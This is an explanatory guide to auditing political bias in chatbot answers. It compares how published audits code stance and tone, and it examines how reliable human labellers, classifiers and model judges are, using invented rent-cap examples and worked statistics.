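> Rising rents are wrecking families, and more children will lose their schools this year. The city should bring in the cap, even if a few landlords sell up.

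Answer 2 replies to a request for a leaflet giving both sides:

> A cap would protect tenants from sudden increases and make budgeting easier. It could also discourage building and reduce spending on repairs.

Answer 3 replies to a neutral request for information:

> Builders expect a cap to delay new projects. Landlords expect to spend less on repairs, lenders expect to charge more, and letting agents expect longer waiting lists. Tenants' groups expect steadier rents. Reasonable people disagree.

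Answer 4 replies to a neutral request for an opinion:

> What a great question! A cap might be just right for the city, or it might not. It depends on so many things.

Answer 5 replies to a request for a letter against the cap:

> Dear councillors, please reject the rent cap. Our city has a proud tradition of welcoming builders, and with your help young families can look forward to a bright future.

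| Answer | User stance | Stance | Neutral code | Coverage | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neutral | 2 | – | Mostly for the cap | Negative |
| 2 | Neutral | 3 | Balanced | Even, case for the cap first | Neutral |
| 3 | Neutral | 4 | – | About 80% against, case against first | Neutral |
| 4 | Neutral | 3 | Hedged | Neither side's case | Positive |
| 5 | Against | 5 | – | Only against | Positive |

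Answer 1 recommends the cap and concedes one drawback, so it gets a 2. Answer 3 only reports other people's expectations, but four of the five count against the cap, and the last sentence does not offset them.

The four answers to neutral prompts have labels of 2, 3, 4 and 3, which give a lean of zero. Including the letter that the user requested would move the lean to +0.4, towards opposition. Under the 90% threshold, the label for Answer 3 would change from 4 to 3, and the lean of the first four answers would be –0.25, towards support. Whether to include requested letters and which threshold to use could each change an audit's main result, so both choices belong in the published codebook.

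Inferring positions from the tone column would be misleading, because the only answer in favour of the cap has negative wording and the letter against it has positive wording.

### How four audits label answers

Published audits record different things. The Swedish audit labels positions on the five-point scale. A Washington Post analysis in June 2026 looked at the arguments chatbots presented. OpenAI scores several kinds of bias, and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares how a model answers opposite requests.

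| Audit | What it records | Does the score show a political side? | Role of tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish election | Position on each proposition | Only after matching with party positions | None |
| Washington Post | Left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both | Yes | Not among the reported categories |
| OpenAI | Five kinds of bias, then one overall score | No | Counts when charged language amplifies the user's stance |
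| Anthropic | Whether two opposite requests get equally good answers | No | No separate score, but may influence the rating |

None of the four therefore provides the separate tone column that would let a reader compare tone with position.

#### From agreement to party politics

For the Swedish audit, researchers from Chalmers University of Technology and other universities combined 107 issues with 77 writing tasks, each in neutral, supportive and hostile versions. They sent every prompt once, in Swedish, to each of six models, making 148,302 requests in total. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the texts. The researchers had not finished checking its labels against human ones when they released the paper.

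Ninety-seven of the issues came from voting advice applications, online quizzes that match voters with parties. These quizzes also supplied each party's position on a scale from –2 (completely disagree) to +2 (completely agree). The researchers could therefore first measure the models' stances and then compare them with the parties' positions.

Two of the propositions show why the order matters. One would introduce a third legal gender, and the other would repeal the Gender Recognition Act. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* treats opposition to the former and support for the latter as the conservative positions. The last two rows are calculated from its scores:

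| | Grok | Average of the other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce a third legal gender | –0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Average agreement | +0.73 | +0.81 |
| Average conservative position | +1.19 | –0.02 |

Grok's average agreement score is similar to the other models' scores. Reversing the sign of the third-gender scores, so that positive always means conservative, shows a gap of more than a point between Grok and the others.

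No model opposed any of the 107 propositions in a majority of its texts under neutral prompts. The propositions include both "Owners of independent schools should be allowed to make profits" and a ban on dividends in tax-funded schools, so this pattern can't be a consistent political programme. The prompts may explain part of the pattern, since the paper's example of a neutral prompt requests an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites a text in favour.

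To compare models with parties, the researchers averaged the distance between each model's position and each party's over the 97 propositions. The Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, at 1.45 to 1.52 points. But no model was significantly closer to one party than to another once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

These distances are hard to interpret for a model that often stays neutral. The parties' scale has no zero, so a model that scored zero on every issue would be at least one point from every party. It would be closest to the party that most often chose "agree" or "disagree" over the stronger options. OpenAI's model was neutral in most of its texts on 77 of the 107 issues, so its distances partly reflect how firmly the parties answered.

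Chalmers University of Technology's press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes the results for the whole set of issues. A model that is in the middle on average can still write one-sided texts, so a user who asks about a single issue may get one. DeepSeek's texts were mostly neutral on only 11 issues, and on 38 issues most of them gave only the case in favour.

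#### Counting the arguments presented

The Washington Post asked six models political questions designed by researchers. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* quotes the newspaper's finding that the model behind ChatGPT gave exclusively left-leaning arguments on nearly every question and exclusively right-leaning ones once. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both perspectives in 93% of cases. Grok and Arya, which their developers position as conservative alternatives, leaned left more often than not.

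Counting the arguments for each side can reveal a slant even when an answer states no opinion. The result depends on how much of the second side's case an answer must include to count as presenting both. If one sentence is enough, "both" covers labels 2, 3 and 4 on the five-point scale, and a model could present both sides in 93% of its answers while usually favouring the same side.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers in the Post's test, whereas the OpenAI model in the Swedish audit was the most neutral of the six. The audits used different questions, languages and labelling rules, and possibly different versions of the model. Any of these differences could explain the contrast, so neither result disproves the other.

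#### Scores that do not show a side

OpenAI had GPT-5 thinking grade each answer for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes
- amplifying the political stance of the prompt
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side selectively when the user has not asked for a one-sided account
- declining a political question without a valid reason.

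This separates several things that a single stance label would combine. "I support the cap" and a selective list of its benefits might both get a 1 on the five-point scale, but a developer would correct them in different ways. The grader then combines everything into a score from 0 to 1. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, two older models. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero, so a small positive score does not necessarily indicate a problem.

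OpenAI's rules separate tone from content by allowing a model to mirror the user's tone as long as its reasoning, coverage and facts remain neutral. However, the category for amplifying the user's stance mixes the two, because OpenAI also describes it as "emotional escalation". An angry answer that repeats the user's position could score badly for its anger, its position or both.

To measure even-handedness, Anthropic uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that make the same kind of request from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score poorly. Among models available in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest (97%) and Llama 4 lowest (66%).

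Two equally strong one-sided essays can pass this test, although they would be labeled 1 and 5 on the five-point scale. Anthropic therefore reports separately how often answers acknowledge opposing views. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, but only 35% of its answers mentioned the other side. Users who ask for advocacy may want that combination, but it would be a poor result for neutral questions.

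Graders can also mistake vague answers for fair ones. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5, as the grader, sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one seemed helpful and neutral but had not done what the user asked. Labellers would catch these cases if the codebook required them to decide whether an answer responds to the request before judging whether it is balanced.

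## Assigning the labels and checking them

An audit may have thousands of answers to label using the definitions in its codebook. Trained people can label them, as can a classifier tuned on hand-labelled answers or a panel of model judges. Large audits usually need a program to label most of the answers and people to check how often it is wrong.

### People, tuned classifiers and model judges

Auditors measure programs against human labels, but those labels depend on what the labellers know. Burnham describes two tweets praising Univision, a Spanish-language broadcaster that had a dispute with Donald Trump. Labellers marked one "against" Trump and the other "neutral", apparently because only some of them knew about the dispute. In Burnham's own test data, human coders disagreed on 19.5% of the documents that mentioned Trump and 34.0% of those that did not. Labellers should therefore separately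 label the same practice answers, compare their labels and add any missing facts to the codebook before the real labelling begins.

Burnham compares three kinds of program:

| Program | Hand labels needed for training | Reproducibility | Cost in time and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised classifier | At least 1,000–2,000 per topic, balanced across the labels | High | High |
| Entailment classifier | None | High | Low |
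| Prompted language model | None | Low | High |

An entailment classifier takes a text and a statement, such as "The writer supports the rent cap", and predicts whether a reader would infer from the text that the statement is true. Burnham recommends trying this method first, unless understanding the texts requires knowledge they don't contain. He recommends prompted models mainly for small datasets and for checking other methods.

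He also advises splitting long documents into sentences and labelling the relevant ones. This helps an auditor measure how much of an answer supports each side, but it works less well for the stance label because a balanced answer may consist entirely of one-sided sentences.

#### Tuning against prompting

*Stay Tuned* (Griswold, Robbins and Pollard, 2025) compared tuning with prompting on tweets about Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Two people scored each tweet from –1 to +1 for its stance on each candidate. Their scores agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers used 250 tweets per candidate to tune the models and tested them on 626 others, including 126 that mentioned both men.

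Without tuning, GPT-4o did best, with a correlation of 0.78 between its scores and the human ones. SiEBERT, a classifier trained on sentiment data, reached 0.54 on tweets that mentioned only Biden. For stance on Biden in tweets that mentioned both candidates, VADER's scores had almost no relation to the human ones, with a correlation of –0.1.

Tuning GPT-4o on the hand-scored tweets gave the best results overall, but its advantage over giving the model four scored examples in the prompt, or asking it to explain its reasoning first, was often not statistically significant. Tuning helped the older GPT-3.5 more. Asking for sentiment instead of stance worked relatively badly, especially when a tweet mentioned both candidates.

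These results favour prompting a capable model over collecting a thousand labels for every issue. Faulborn and colleagues reduced the labelling needed for tuning by training one classifier, on 1,320 labelled answers, to recognise agreement with many different statements. Griswold and colleagues still advise checking any method against human labels, partly because accuracy varied by target. Even with the prompt that asked for reasoning, GPT-4o's scores for politicians' tweets correlated with the politicians' parties at 0.88 for tweets about Trump and 0.80 for tweets about Biden.

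Griswold and colleagues describe stance detection as estimating the "emotive tone" of a text towards a topic. This limits their study for anyone worried about tone, because a program could match their human scores well by measuring targeted sentiment.

#### Checks on longer texts

Model judges do less well on some longer texts. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three model judges and three volunteers rated 100 political answers by language models on a scale from –3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right). The correlation between the two groups' average ratings was 0.63. The researchers chose answers from the condition in which the judges agreed least, so the correlation may be higher for the other answers.

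*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.68 between labels from Llama 3 70B and a human annotator on 60 documents related to Supreme Court cases. On 20 of those documents, the correlation between two human annotators was 0.76. The model's labels seem almost as close to a person's as a second person's would be, but the correlation between people is based on only 20 documents and could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 0.9.

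Correlation also fails to detect when a judge's ratings are consistently too far to one side. If people rate four answers –1, 0, 1 and 2, and a judge rates them –2, –1, 0 and 1, the correlation is perfect. Yet the judge puts every answer one point too far to the left, so the reported lean will be wrong by the same amount. An auditor should therefore publish the average difference between the judge's labels and the human ones as well as the correlation.

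### What agreement between judges measures

Chalkidis used three models as judges: DeepSeek V4 Pro from China, Mistral Large 3 from the European Union and Nemotron 3 Ultra from the United States. None shares a developer with the models under audit. Krippendorff's alpha for their labels was 0.91 on answers to templated prompts and 0.82 on answers to model-written prompts.

Alpha compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement that would arise by chance:

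α = 1 – (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement is the average distance between labels that different judges gave to the same answer. The expected disagreement is the average distance between labels drawn at random from the whole set. Like Cohen's kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On a five-point scale, the ordinal version that Chalkidis used treats a 1 and a 5 as further apart than a 3 and a 4.

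Alpha depends on how varied the answers are. Suppose the observed disagreement is 0.2. If the answers are spread across the scale and the expected disagreement is 2.0, alpha is 0.90. If most answers are neutral and the expected disagreement is 0.5, alpha falls to 0.60, even though the judges disagree by the same amount.

This may explain part of Chalkidis's results. He suggests that alpha was lower for model-written prompts because the answers were more hedged and harder to label. Those answers were also closer to neutral on average, which would lower alpha even if they were no harder to label. Agreement was lowest on the war in Ukraine, at 0.60 for templates and 0.72 for model-written prompts. GPT 5.4 mini's answers to the templates leaned towards Ukraine whichever side the prompt took, so the labels probably varied little. The judges may also have disagreed about the war itself, since DeepSeek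 differed from the other two more than they did from each other.

#### Why agreeing judges can be wrong

A high alpha shows that the judges apply the scale in much the same way, but people might apply it differently. Chalkidis acknowledges that he did not compare the judges' labels with human ones.

A majority vote corrects a judge's mistake only when the other judges don't make it too. Suppose each of three judges is right about 80% of answers and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right about 90%:

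0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is right about only 80%, and alpha is 1.

Language models seem to share mistakes. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, had nine models label 12,000 news articles, drawn equally from those that an existing dataset classed as left, centre and right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, but it matched the dataset on only 48% of articles, where guessing would match 33% (Cohen's kappa of 0.22). The commercial models other than DeepSeek still largely agreed with one another. All of them chose "centre" too often, so a panel of them could be nearly unanimous and still hide much of the difference between left and right.

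The dataset may explain some of the mismatch. Its labels are coarse, and Kennedy and colleagues could not confirm that their instructions matched those given to the original annotators. But the study shows that agreement alone is weak evidence that the judges' labels are correct. An auditor who checks only the answers the judges disagree on will miss the errors they share, so the human check needs a random sample that includes unanimous cases.

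### Judges with political leanings

A judge that scores answers too close to the centre makes every model look more neutral than it is. If it does this more to one side than the other, it also creates a false lean. Suppose 50 answers favour the left and 50 favour the right. If a judge recognises 80% of the left-wing answers and 60% of the right-wing ones, and calls the rest neutral, the audit will count 40 left-wing answers and 30 right-wing ones, a false gap of ten.

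In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content and 2.0% of far-right content. Both rates are so low that these labels would be a poor basis for an audit even if the rates were equal.

A judge may also respond to the topic instead of the argument. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) describes a tool that analyses news coverage. When asked to explain its decisions, the tool's labelling model tended to associate climate change and women's healthcare with Democrats, and immigration and crime with Republicans, whatever the article argued. The paper treats differences between articles about the same event as more informative than any single label. An auditor can likewise compare different models' answers to the same prompts. Asking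 the judge about a proposition instead of a party, as the codebook does, also helps.

Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture*, an essay by the political scientist Andrew Hall, criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for using their own models as judges in their bias studies. Hall argues that a model may be unable to detect biases that it shares, and that the public is unlikely to trust companies that grade themselves. Choosing judges from other developers, as Chalkidis did, addresses the second objection better than the first, since models from different companies can have the same political leaning.

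To measure a judge's leaning, the auditor needs hand labels and a separate error rate for each side. If the judge misses 10% of the answers for the rent cap and 30% of those against it, the average error rate of 20% hides the difference. The labellers should include both supporters and opponents of the cap. Otherwise, the test may only show that the judge shares the labellers' politics.

### When tone affects the stance label

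A judge asked to label stance may still rely on tone, so an audit that replaces its sentiment scorer with a stance prompt could keep part of the original error.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, tested whether a text's sentiment biases the stance labels that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B assign. They used three collections of labelled texts, including the tweet collection from Mohammad and colleagues, and divided each by sentiment. Both models tended to label positive texts as supportive and negative ones as opposed, even when the true stance was different.

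To measure this, the researchers calculated the share of texts of each stance that the model labelled correctly, separately for each kind of sentiment, and took the standard deviation of those shares. If a model correctly labels 90% of the "against" texts, 60% of the "favour" texts and 50% of the neutral ones, the standard deviation is 17 points. A model that labelled every stance equally accurately would score 0. With a plain stance prompt, the scores averaged over the three kinds of sentiment ranged from 17 to 29.

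The researchers then told the models that sentiment was a misleading cue. This raised the score in four of the six combinations of model and dataset and clearly lowered it in only one. Telling the judge to "ignore the tone" is therefore unreliable, although newer models may follow the instruction better.

A model could score badly on this measure even if tone did not affect its labels. It may mislabel supportive texts with negative wording because they are harder to understand, for example when they attack the target's rival without naming the target. Separating the effects of tone and difficulty requires texts that differ only in tone.

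*What You Say and How You Say It* (Hartland, Braun and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether sentiment biases automatic stance labels, using hand-coded texts in nine European languages. The texts are by politicians, journalists and members of the public, and cover migration, gender and climate change. The conference abstract describes the design but gives no results, so it doesn't show how large the effect is outside English.

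The wording of a judge's instructions could add to the problem. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) uses a prompt, following Röttger and colleagues, that reserves the "against" end of the scale for texts that highlight the "negative aspects" of the issue. This works for a policy such as a rent cap but not for a problem such as climate change, where people who want urgent action emphasize the negative aspects. Instructions that name the position at each end of the scale avoid this confusion.

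#### Evidence from rewritten answers

Rewriting a text in a different tone isolates the effect of tone. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Justice or Prejudice?* to test language models that judge which of two answers is better. They had a language model add emotion to an answer without changing its content, then checked whether the verdict changed.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated the test with newer judges. They gave the judges pairs of correct answers to mathematics and science questions, one clearer than the other, and rewrote one answer in each pair to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. Some of the judges were typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. A typical decision model chose the better answer 99% of the time with the original wording,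 but only 42% of the time when the better answer had an emotional tone. Across all the bias tests, the decision models were more biased than the language models from 2026, but the same prompts tended to mislead both.

These judges were rating quality, and a fearful explanation of fractions is arguably a worse answer. An angry argument for a rent cap, however, takes the same stance as a calm one. The 42% figure therefore can't be applied to stance labels, but it is a good reason to test a judge before relying on it.

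#### The rewriting test for stance

An auditor can adapt the method as follows:

1. Draw a sample of answers with known stance, including some from each pole.
2. Rewrite each one in flat, warm and harsh wording without changing its position, facts or arguments.
3. Have people who don't know the purpose of the test confirm that the position is the same in all three, and discard any set that fails.
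4. Have the judge label every version in random order, and label the flat version twice.

Here is one invented answer in three versions. The flat version reads:

> The city should adopt the rent cap. It would help more tenants stay in their neighbourhoods.

The warm version adds a friendly opening:

> It's wonderful to see so many people taking part in this debate. The city should adopt the rent cap. It would help more tenants stay in their neighbourhoods.

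The harsh version replaces it with a bitter one:

> This miserable debate has dragged on for far too long. The city should adopt the rent cap. It would help more tenants stay in their neighbourhoods.

All three get label 1 (exclusively for the cap). Changing only the opening keeps the argument identical, but it is a mild test. Rewording the argument is a harder test but a riskier one, because "brutal rent rises" is harsher than "rent rises" and also adds a reason for a cap.

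The next table shows invented results for 200 answers, half for the cap and half against it:

| | Flat | Flat, second run | Warm | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers for the cap that the judge labels "in favour" (of 100) | 92 | 92 | 95 | 78 |
| Answers against the cap that the judge labels "in favour" (of 100) | 5 | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Total share labelled "in favour" | 48.5% | 48.5% | 54.5% | 40.5% |
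| Labels that differ from the first flat run (of 200) | – | 6 | 16 | 22 |

Six labels changed when the judge saw the same text again, so about 3% of labels change even without a rewrite. Lukassen and colleagues subtract this figure from the share of labels that change after a rewrite. Here, that leaves an effect of 5% for warm wording and 8% for harsh wording.

The labels also tended to change in the same direction as the tone. Of the 22 labels that changed under harsh wording, 19 moved away from "in favour", and of the 16 that changed under warm wording, 14 moved towards it. Random errors would split more evenly between the two directions.

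True support is 50% in every column, but the measured share is 14 points higher with warm wording than with harsh wording. An auditor who used this judge to compare a model that writes warmly with one that writes harshly could report a 14-point political difference that doesn't exist. The comparison would be much more reliable if both models wrote in the same tone.

A judge that fails the test may improve with a clearer proposition or a few labelled examples in which tone and stance conflict. Li and colleagues instead trained a second, smaller model to correct the judge's labels. Its training data included texts they had rewritten in a different tone without changing the stance, and this reduced the bias. With any remedy, the auditor needs new answers for the repeat test, because a prompt adjusted to fit the first sample may work only on that sample.

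### Correcting a share for known errors

Even a judge that passes these tests will make some mistakes. If the auditor knows how often it makes them, the formula that recovers support from tone scores also works for stance labels.

The detection rate, which is the share of favouring answers that the judge labels "in favour", takes the place of a. The false positive rate, which is the share of all other answers that it labels that way, takes the place of b. Suppose the judge labels 62% of answers "in favour", catches 90% of the favouring answers and mislabels 10% of the others:

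(0.62 – 0.10) / (0.90 – 0.10) = 0.52 / 0.80 = 0.65

The corrected share is 65%. As a check, 90% of 65 is 58.5 and 10% of 35 is 3.5, which add up to 62.

The correction fails if the error rates come from answers unlike those in the audit. In the rewriting test, the judge labelled 40.5% of the harsh answers "in favour". Correcting this with the rates from the flat answers (92% and 5%) gives 41%, far from the true 50%. Using the rates from the harsh answers (78% and 3%) gives 50%. As with tone scores, the auditor therefore needs separate error rates for each issue and model.

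Small samples also make the correction imprecise. If the rates of 90% and 10% come from 100 favouring answers and 100 others, the 95% margin of error on the corrected share is about 5 points, not counting chance variation in the measured share. That is larger than the 3 points by which the correction changed the result. The correction can also produce impossible estimates. With the same error rates, a measured share of 8% gives a corrected share of –2.5%, a sign that the true share is probably close to zero or that the rates are wrong.

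The sample also has to be drawn in the right way. An auditor might check 100 answers that the judge labelled "in favour" and 100 that it did not. In the example, about 94% of the first group and 17% of the second would really be in favour. Those figures answer a different question from the two rates in the formula, and putting them into it would give 58%. The correct way to use them is to weight them by the size of each group:

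0.62 × 0.944 + 0.38 × 0.171 = 0.65

On a five-point scale, the auditor needs more than two error rates. They need to know how often the judge mistakes each label for each of the others, which takes many more hand labels. A correction also can't fix errors in the human labels it relies on. If the labellers wrongly treat every hedged answer as opposition, the corrected share of opposition will include those answers too. The correction also doesn't show which individual answers the judge got wrong.

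### Ratings by readers

An auditor can also ask ordinary readers which side an answer seems to favour. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall did this in 2025. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. They compared answers in pairs without knowing which models had written them. Grimmer explains in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that the researchers asked which answer was more biased, or whether both or neither were biased, and then asked the direction of any bias.

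*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies in the study, and Democrats in models from seven. Individual models differed widely. Fox Business reports an average slant of –0.17 towards the Democrats for OpenAI's o3, with a perceived Democratic slant on 27 topics and none on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged –0.02, with a perceived Democratic slant on six topics, a Republican slant on three and neither on 21.

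OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted in the first round, but Free Systems reports that Grok did when the researchers tested newer models in late summer 2025. Republicans again perceived more slant than Democrats did, and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in three of the five main models.

Hall and his colleagues also found that models' ratings of political slant often differed from the public's. Model judges may have improved since 2025, but an auditor who wants to know how readers perceive an answer still has to ask readers.

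#### Is perceived slant stance, tone or both?

Perceived slant probably depends on stance, tone and other things, including what an answer leaves out and what the reader believes. People rated one answer, from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, as left-leaning. It said the United States should abolish the death penalty, a clear stance. It also described human life as "always valuable" and, as Harrison notes, did not mention victims' families or deterrence. The rating can't show how much each of these contributed.

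The researchers' experiment with neutral instructions has the same limitation. When they told models to be neutral, people saw less slant in the answers. These answers presented arguments from both sides and used more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". Readers may have responded to the fairer coverage, the cautious wording or both. Hall suggests that even a tone of "I'll just tell you facts" could strike some people as biased.

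The differences between the parties show that ratings also depend on the reader. If a Republican and a Democrat rate the same answer differently, its stance and tone cannot explain the difference, because both read the same words. An average rating therefore depends on who takes part, and a survey of committed Democrats could make the same models look more neutral. A neutral rating also does not mean that an answer is accurate. Hall acknowledges that people may perceive a correct statement as slanted and a false one as fair.

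An auditor can separate these influences by showing each reader one randomly chosen version of an answer from the rewriting test and asking which side it favours. Tone affects perceived slant if harsh and flat versions with the same position get different ratings, and stance affects it if equally flat answers with opposite positions do. With enough readers from each party, the auditor could also see whether tone influences one party's readers more than the other's.
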